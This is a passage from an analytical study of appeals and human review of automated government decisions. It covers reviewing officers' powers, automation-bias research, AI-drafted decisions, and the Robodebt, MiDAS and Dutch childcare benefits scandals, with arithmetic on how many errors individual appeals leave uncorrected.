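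Austrian courts go furthest in replacing the automated decision. According to Matthias Zußner, the Austrian contributor, the Federal Finance Court must establish the relevant facts, decide the case itself and give its own reasons, and may not adopt the program's result without examining it. An administrative court would do the same for the restaurant owner's bonus, and ordinary legislation cannot take away her right to bring the case. The lack of a strong internal appeal does much less harm if a judge has these powers and hears cases quickly.

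In British judicial review, the court normally quashes an unlawful decision and the authority makes a new one. The court can also declare what the law requires. The benefits tribunal, by contrast, can revise the award itself, so a PIP claimant who wins does not need another decision from the department. Dutch courts can order a new decision within a fixed time and say what it must address. They can also replace the annulled decision with their own.

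If a court only sends the housing refusal back, the same program could refuse the applicant again, and she might have to appeal a second time before returning to court. A judge who cannot award the benefit can prevent this by ordering an official to make the new decision and take the lease into account.

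## What the reviewing officer must be able to do, and how well people do it

A judge can order an official to reconsider the housing refusal, but the second review may be no better. An official who sees only the program's output will probably confirm it, and one who lacks the power to change it must confirm it. Regulators have begun to set out what a reviewer needs, and researchers have tested how often people notice an algorithm's mistakes. Most of this work concerns people who check outputs before they take effect, which is a different job from deciding an appeal.

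### What the officer needs to see

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human intervention" for a review that someone requests afterwards. The reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and has to consider any further evidence from the person affected. Spot checks by the authority don't count as human intervention, because the person affected does not start them.

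In the housing case, the officer would need the extract from the population register, the income figures, the program's rules as they stood on the day of the refusal, and the applicant's letter with the lease. The refusal is the least useful document in the file because it contains only the result.

The date of the rules matters because authorities update their programs. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, recommend that a government system be able to reproduce any contested decision, which requires keeping old versions of the program and good records. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls this traceability and compares a system's logs to the minutes and files of a traditional procedure. Without such records, an officer who reruns a March decision in June and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the program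 or the register has changed, or whether something went wrong in March.

But reproducing a refusal does not show that it was correct. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) turns features of Australian administrative law into questions for designers, including whether a review by an algorithm would simply produce the same decision. In the housing case it would, so the officer needs information from outside the system. In a dispute about facts, that information will usually come from the appellant.

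### Checking the facts, the rule and the circumstances

Suppose the income limit is 2,000 euros a month. The applicant earns 1,500, and the program has added 1,100 for her son. The officer compares the register with the lease, and if the lease isn't conclusive, she can call the applicant and ask for other evidence, such as a utility bill in the son's name. The officer also has to check that the program applied the law correctly. The statute might count income after tax while the program counts it before tax, and she can check this with the statute and a calculator.

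The officer then has to read the applicant's letter for anything the program has no field for. Landau and colleagues give the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity". A program may test for certain signs of it, but the law does not limit patients to those signs, so patients must be able to put forward others on appeal.

| What went wrong | What reveals it | What the officer needs |
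|---|---|---|
| The register lists a son who has moved out | The lease | The data the program used, and the power to prefer other evidence |
| The program counts income before tax, but the law counts it after tax | A calculation by hand | The program's rules in a form she can read |
| The program ignores a hardship clause | The applicant's letter | Time to read it, and authority to apply the clause |
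| A learned model flags the applicant as a likely fraud | An inquiry into the facts behind the suspicion | The data that raised the score, and evidence that does not come from the model |

The reviewing officer cannot redo the calculation behind a fraud score, but she can often investigate the suspected facts herself. If the authority suspects the applicant of hiding a partner's income, for example, the officer can investigate whether there is a partner. If she finds nothing except the score, she has no facts on which to uphold the refusal.

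Some mistakes are obvious to anyone who looks. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud and an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. The draft is for organisations that check outputs before deciding, but it says the same points are relevant to a review afterwards. It warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if the human cannot consider anything beyond the algorithm's data. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the regulator's finished guidelines in July 2025.

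The review should end in a new decision. If the officer accepts the lease, she recalculates the household's income as 1,500 euros and grants the benefit from the date it should have started. If she rejects it, she has to explain why she believes the register instead. The ICO also wants a record of how the human carried out the review. A judge could use such a record to check whether anyone had opened the lease.

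### Authority, separation, time and training

The Dutch regulator describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees immediately that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never been told how to change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, therefore asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that the reviewer's task description include the power to override the system.

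The formal power to override a system may not be enough. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. The housing officer also needs the power to treat the register as wrong for this appeal, even though another office maintains it. Otherwise she can only tell the applicant to have the register corrected and apply again.

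The reviewing officer should not report to the team that runs the program. That team has an interest in showing that the program works, and whoever translated the statute into code will probably read it the same way again. The EDPS checklist partly addresses this by calling for more than one person to check high-stakes decisions independently. But the officer should not be completely isolated, because she needs someone who can tell her what the program did. The Dutch regulator suggests teams in which people who know the subject work with people who know the algorithm. For an appeal, this seems fine as long as the technical staff explain the result and the officer decides whether it stands.

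The Dutch regulator does not set a minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns about daily targets. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload and for reviewers to have no other tasks while reviewing. An authority could set a reasonable limit by timing some appeals. If it takes an hour to read the file, make a telephone call and write the reasons, an officer can decide about seven appeals a day, and an officer who closes forty is not doing all of that work for each one.

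Reviewers need training in the benefit as well as the program. The Dutch regulator asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. In its checklist, the EDPS proposes testing this from time to time and including cases in which the system is known to have failed in the training. Landau and colleagues recommend special training for the staff and administrative judges who decide appeals.

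Little of this is binding. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, points out that the GDPR makes organisations responsible for human intervention but sets no quality requirements for the humans. The AI Act requires competent and trained overseers, but not for the simple housing program. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

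### Early experiments and Green's critique

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. The same book describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people files about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

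Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a more encouraging result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other information contradicted. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not favor advice that matched stereotypes, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

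These experiments resemble an appeal more than the aviation studies do, because participants had evidence against the prediction in front of them. They show that people do not always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. That is only partly reassuring, since people can also defer too much to colleagues.

Green was much more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency shift blame to the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before the public gets a say on the plan.

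Green's first argument has the same limit as Huq's, since most of the evidence concerned people who adjust predictions, not officers who have a lease to read. His second argument applies to appeals too, because an authority could use appeals as an excuse for leaving its register unreliable. The EDPS checklist takes a similar position to Green's and advises against using any system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

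### Newer evidence

The effect can be large even among experts. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some deliberately wrong. The most experienced rated about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The radiologists had the image in front of them, just as an official has the file, so access to the original evidence does not by itself protect against a wrong suggestion. But a mammogram needs much more interpretation than a lease showing that someone lives elsewhere.

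In the largest recent experiment, which concerned discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. According to the team's conference abstract, they followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, regardless of which AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

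The professionals were deciding cases for the first time, and no rejected candidate was there to object. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single file, so this result applies more to routine checks than to appeals. The interview finding that participants put their company's interests above fairness probably does apply to appeals. A reviewing officer whose department needs to save money may feel similar pressure.

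*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It defined automation bias as switching to a wrong answer because a decision-support system recommended it. The rate was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. Both rates are low compared with the radiologists' errors, perhaps partly because people started with an answer of their own. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice, which they were still reluctant to follow. The automation bias rates also cover only wrong recommendations that people accepted, so they don't show how often an officer would overlook a hardship that the program never mentioned.

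People who have the right to intervene do not always use it where it is most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that in an online prediction task by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Those people had to sense for themselves that a number was wrong, whereas a reviewing officer has an appellant who explains why the decision is wrong.

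In a field experiment on child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), social workers decided which reports about children to investigate, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. Among children with a high score of 20 whom the workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the workers had no access to the score, but only about 0.1 above when they did. The workers with access seem to have used the score to catch dangerous cases while still recognising some children whom it had rated too high. The estimated gain from making them defer to the score a little more was not significant. This is good evidence that experienced staff can add something to an algorithm, although these workers were allocating investigations rather than reviewing appeals against refusals.

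### Watching outputs and deciding a contested case

An official who monitors a program sees a long series of results, nearly all correct. In the earlier example of a thousand housing applications with ten wrong refusals, she would find one mistake in every hundred files. After a few days of agreeing with the program, she would have little reason to read the next file carefully. An officer who hears appeals sees mistakes more often. If twenty people appeal and five are right, one file in four contains a mistake.

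Applicants largely determine which decisions the reviewing officer sees by choosing whether to appeal. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Its experiment concerned a procedure that uses scores to send some of an AI model's outputs to humans, and it did not test the reviewers. An appeal relies instead on applicants' knowledge of their own cases, which can include facts that are missing from the data and that no confidence score could reflect.

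The appeal officer also has a specific claim to test, new evidence to test it against, and a particular person to answer. These are good reasons to expect better results than in most of the experiments, but they are not proof, because none of the experiments gave a reviewer both a complaint from the person affected and a document that had not been given to the algorithm.

Officers may still judge appeals poorly. The refusal is usually the first thing in the file, and the Dutch regulator notes that people's judgement tends to be anchored by what they see first. With three in four appeals rightly failing, an officer can also come to expect the next one to fail. The ICO has noticed something similar in recruitment, where a manager may consider a successful candidate's answers properly but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. If thousands of appeals arrive at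 once, the officer is again monitoring a stream of cases.

It would help if the officer read the applicant's letter and evidence and wrote down a provisional view before looking at the program's result. The Dutch regulator recommends a version of this for checks before a decision, under the name "cognitive forcing". This suits appeals less well because the officer already knows that the program refused the application, but she can still form a view before reading its reasons.

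An authority could also test how well its own officers review appeals. The EDPS checklist suggests slipping artificial errors into reviewers' work, and ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. For appeals, the authority could prepare fictional files with known answers, some with a decisive document and some without, and mix them in with real ones. If officers granted only six in ten of the appeals that plainly deserved to succeed, it would know that its human review was weak. It should include undeserving appeals as well, since an officer who grants everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

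### When the officer uses AI

Officers with heavy workloads will want an AI model to summarise long letters, find the relevant provision and draft decisions. *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) describes agencies using algorithms both to give reviewing officers recommendations and to check the quality of their work. The difference matters for appeals because a recommendation can influence an officer before she forms her own view, while a quality check comes afterwards.

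An officer who uses AI to search for case law or check her arithmetic is still deciding the appeal. But Landau and colleagues describe a loan officer who may approve only applicants with a credit score above 580. When she refuses someone with a score of 580, the algorithm has made the decision. The EDPS similarly treats a process as automated if the human accepts an output mainly because a system produced it.

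Signing an AI's draft may or may not count as human review. A sensible test is whether the officer read the appellant's evidence herself and could realistically have reached a different result. Reading only the AI's summary does not pass, however carefully she considers it, because the summary may omit evidence that would decide the appeal, such as a lease. Outsiders can check this only if the file contains the draft, the officer's changes and some record of which documents she opened. Spanish authorities often keep no record of the drafts of ordinary decisions, so they would have to change that practice.

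Warning officers that the AI sometimes makes mistakes probably won't be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI they knew was usually right, and finds that giving them meaningful help was difficult. It is safer for the officer to reach a provisional decision first and then ask the AI what she has missed. This saves less time than signing drafts written by the AI, but it uses the AI where it could help the applicant most, for example by pointing out a document on page forty that the officer overlooked.

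A harder objection is that the AI may be better at deciding appeals. Suppose 400 people appeal and 100 of them should succeed. Officers working alone would grant 80 of those 100 appeals, while an AI would grant 95 without granting any that should fail. Requiring a human to decide would then leave 15 more people without a benefit they are owed, which makes it hard to justify the requirement as a protection for them.

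The authority could avoid most of that loss by letting the AI grant appeals and leaving refusals to officers, as Finnish Customs does with some requests. The AI would grant 95 appeals, and the officers would decide the other 305, of which only five, or about one in sixty, would deserve to succeed. The officers would again be reviewing results that are almost all correct, which is when people most often stop checking. They might catch one or two of the five. As the AI becomes more accurate, officers add less to accuracy unless they decide some files without knowing what the AI concluded.

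An authority that wanted to rely on the AI would first need to test it on appeals with new evidence, including forged leases and honest but badly written letters. A good score on ordinary applications would not be enough, because appeals contain the cases that the first program got wrong. If the AI passed the test, the GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, would still require human intervention.

However, accuracy would be a good reason to offer the AI's review in addition to an officer's. The applicant could send the lease, get an answer within minutes, and still ask for an officer if the AI's review went against her. Many people would probably accept the quick answer, which would give officers more time for those who wanted to explain their case to a person or who thought the machine had got it wrong twice.

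## Errors that affect thousands of people and the limits of individual appeals

When one fault in a program produces thousands of wrong decisions, each successful appeal corrects only one of them, however good the reviewing officer is. This happened in Australia and Michigan. In the Netherlands, one harsh reading of the law harmed thousands of parents, and for years appealing did not help most of them either.

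### How Robodebt worked

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid someone over a year, or part of one, but not in each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the tax office's totals with the income claimants declared. If the two differed a lot, an official looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay records. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

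Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years alone. It asked people to explain online any difference between the income they had declared and the total their employer had reported. If someone did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department then treated any amount above the declared income as undeclared earnings and demanded repayment of the benefit.

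Suppose a man earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the financial year. He then loses his job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above 100 in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
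|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income over the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The department also charged a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the demand to 6,435 dollars. He owes nothing.

Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, points out that it works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

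The man could have avoided the debt by sending his payslips, but the department was asking about earnings up to five years old, and its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to reply online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department.

From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officials used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, about three quarters of those who had gone through the online system. In May 2020 the government estimated that it would have to refund about 470,000 debts.

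Officials took part in some of these decisions. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and it later hired many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly. But the manual version also relied on the tax office's totals when people did not reply, so involving officials did not remove the fault.

### Why rulings for individuals did not stop it

People could ask the department for an internal review. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran these reviews in 2017, agreed that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. But people in the department still thought it could rely on tax office data when it could not contact employers. A reviewer who shared that view could correct a debt if the person found their payslips, but had no reason to question averaging itself.

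People could next appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department and could make a fresh decision. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. He ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal rejected averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The Royal Commission found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law.

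About four in five of these rulings went against averaging, so the appeal worked well for the people who got that far. The department carried out each ruling for the person who had appealed but went on averaging everyone else's income.

The department could ignore the rulings partly because nobody outside knew about them. The tribunal held these hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the case public, but the department did not appeal. It also failed to tell other tribunal members about the rulings, as the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records. It then justified ignoring them partly on the ground that members disagreed. Neither the department nor the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had a system for finding rulings that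 mattered beyond one case. When a new head of the department asked in 2018 whether it had made an error in a case Carney had decided, its chief lawyer replied that it had not.

Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, by a claimant named Masterton, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule. An authority can deal with any number of individual challenges this way, because each claimant gets what she asked for and has little reason to continue. The parties settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not show that a debt existed. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling.

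### The findings and the compensation

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission concluded that Robodebt was a massive systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

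The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action for another 112 million dollars. The claimants' lawyers later challenged that settlement, which did not reflect what the Royal Commission uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement of 548.5 million dollars, the largest in an Australian class action, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share 475 million dollars of it, an average of 3,800 dollars each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. The bill to do so passed in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation)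 Bill 2026* (2026).

The money came too late for some. SBS News reports that people went without food and that some died by suicide.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which could both detect suspected fraud and rule on it. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could decide without an official that she had committed fraud. The agency then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the amount to be repaid.

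The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the first two years. It found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which an official had taken some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not show exactly what the officials contributed. But nearly 10,000 of the findings that involved an official were false accusations.

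In Michigan, a claimant could appeal to an administrative law judge within 30 days, and judges overturned many of the findings that reached them. But the agency had sent many notices to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. The agency carried out its full review after a federal lawsuit, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle another case.

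### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Other families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. Most of these were assisted decisions, since an official normally handled the file.

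If a parent then could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, even if only a few hundred euros were missing. These demands caused the worst harm, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

Many parents objected and then went to court. The authority left objections unanswered for long periods and sometimes gave the courts incomplete files. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, also read the law as requiring full repayment, and it upheld the authority's demands for years before changing its interpretation in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

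The Dutch failure was different from Robodebt. Most of the Australian rulings identified the fault, but the department ignored their reasoning. In the Netherlands, the highest court agreed with the authority's view of the law, so most further appeals would have failed.

### How many errors appeals leave standing

Suppose an authority issues *N* decisions and a share *w* of them is wrong. A share *a* of the people who receive a wrong decision appeal, and the reviewer corrects the error in a share *c* of those appeals. The number of errors left is then *N* × *w* × (1 − *a* × *c*).

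If 20 per cent of 100,000 demands for repayment are wrong, that makes 20,000 wrong demands. If reviewers correct 80 per cent of the wrong demands that are appealed, the number corrected depends mainly on how many people appeal.

Measured rates of challenge vary widely. British claimants asked for reconsideration of 20 per cent of first decisions on the Personal Independence Payment. In Australia, the tribunal ruled on income averaging in 545 cases, while the government refunded 381,000 people, or about one ruling for every 700 people refunded. This ratio leaves out people who asked only for an internal review, but it shows roughly how few had the fault considered by someone independent.

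| Share of wrongly affected people who appeal | Appeals | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 700 (tribunal rulings on Robodebt) | 29 | 23 | 19,977 |
| 20% (British reconsideration) | 4,000 | 3,200 | 16,800 |
| 50% (assumed) | 10,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |

The British rate covers all claimants, and those with wrong decisions may be more likely to appeal. But even if half of them appealed, most of the errors would remain.

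Increasing the number of appeals would correct more errors than improving the reviewers. At the British appeal rate of 20 per cent, reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time would correct 800 more errors if they were always right. If the appeal rate rose to 50 per cent and the reviewers did not improve, they would correct 4,800 more.

### Reopening like cases

The obvious remedy is to make the authority look for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds. If it found and corrected 90 per cent of the 16,800 errors left at the British rate, 1,680 would remain.

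Correcting all the affected decisions is easiest when a programmer has misread a rule, because the authority can fix the program and run the old cases again. It is harder when the data are wrong. In the housing case, the authority cannot tell from its register which other adult children have moved out, but it can list every household where an adult child's wages led to the refusal and ask who lives there.

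Someone also has to decide which cases are alike, and an authority that would have to pay thousands of people has a strong reason to treat each successful appeal as an exception. It could concede an appeal early to avoid a ruling, as the department tried to do with Masterton. The duty to look for similar cases should therefore cover appeals the authority concedes as well as those it loses. If the authority decides not to reopen any similar cases, it should have to publish its reasons.

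An authority should not have to reopen 100,000 files because one reviewer misread the law. If it disagrees with a ruling, it can take a test case to a higher tribunal or a court and stop collecting the disputed debts in the meantime. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a 2021 Federal Court passage on Robodebt, which said that much of the hardship could have been avoided if the government had either heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them.

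Australia has not fully solved this problem. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts with another method, income apportionment. The department said in October that it would review the affected debts under its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's.

### Reporting reversals to the people who run the system

An authority can reopen similar cases only if the people responsible for the program learn that appeals are succeeding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies and found that they often left tribunal cases to their in-house lawyers. Only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from those cases. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives and decision-makers on how often the tribunal overturned decisions, which cases the agency settled, and what the rulings had in common.

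Landau and colleagues add that a high rate of challenges may mean that an agency should redesign a system or stop using it, and that every system should have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using it. But a low rate is weak evidence that a system works, since Robodebt would have looked almost free of complaints if judged only by tribunal rulings. The share of appeals that succeed for the same reason is a better warning, because it can reveal a fault even when few people appeal.

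Publishing appeal decisions also matters, because it lets claimants and their advisers use earlier rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier decisions on benefits that involve significant points of law or policy. According to Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, the government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

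### Checks that do not depend on an appeal

Automatic human review of every adverse decision, which Tahirí Moreno favours, would reach people who never appeal, but it is expensive on this scale. Spending one hour on each of the 20,000 cases that Robodebt opened every week would have taken more than 500 full-time officials. The reviews would also have achieved little if the officials had applied the same averaging rule. Officials did look at the Dutch parents' files, and the Michigan figures show that many wrong accusations can survive some human involvement.

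Auditing a sample of decisions is cheaper than reviewing every one. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. But an auditor who checked only whether the program followed the department's instructions would have passed Robodebt, because it averaged income as the department intended. The auditor would also have had to compare some of the debts with payslips and read the statute to find the errors.

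The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate without waiting for a complaint, examined the scheme in 2017, but his report accepted that its rules reflected the law. The Department of Social Services had withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then supplied it while falsely claiming that the scheme had since changed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people.

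The Ombudsman's office was also at fault, because it did not get its own legal advice. Ministers then cited its report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, so a weak investigation was probably worse than none. The Royal Commission recommended that the law require departments and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, and that it give investigators more power when they enter a department's premises.

### Letting associations sue

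An association that represents claimants can challenge the system itself, and the authority cannot end that challenge by cancelling one person's debt. The association can also compare hundreds of files and pay for a lawyer, which few benefit claimants can do.

De Bellis compares how courts would treat an association for unemployed people that wanted to join a claimant's case against a fraud-detection algorithm. Spanish courts would let it take part. American courts would require, among other things, that its members could have sued on their own. Italian and Dutch courts would look at whether the case fell within the association's stated purposes. The association's attempt to join would probably fail in Germany and the United Kingdom, and China does not allow representative actions against the administration.

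Under Dutch law, a decision to start using a system does not count as an administrative decision, so an association may have to go to a civil court to challenge it. A trade union federation and other organisations did so against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, and won in 2020. The court did not order the government to disclose the risk model, but held that without this information it could not establish that the intrusion into private life was justified. It declared the legislation incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

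### Why the individual right is still needed

A judgment like the one on SyRI can stop a system without getting anyone the money they are owed. Similarly, if an auditor reports that 20 per cent of demands are wrong, a claimant still needs someone to decide whether hers is one of them.

Reopening similar cases also misses some people. In the calculation above, 1,680 errors remained after a successful search. Some of the people affected would have unusual circumstances that did not match the pattern, and only an individual appeal could correct their decisions. Mass corrections also create new disputes, such as how much the authority has to refund.

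An appeal can also be much faster. The people who won before Carney in 2017 did not have to wait for the government to accept that averaging was unlawful, while others waited until 2020 for the promise of a refund, and some until 2026 for compensation. Their appeals also provided evidence that a better-run department would have used to stop the scheme in its first year online.

Agencies can also use the right to appeal as an excuse. The department's chief lawyer defended Robodebt partly by pointing out that people had a chance to update their information. That chance was little help to people who never received the letter, and it did not make income averaging lawful for those who did.
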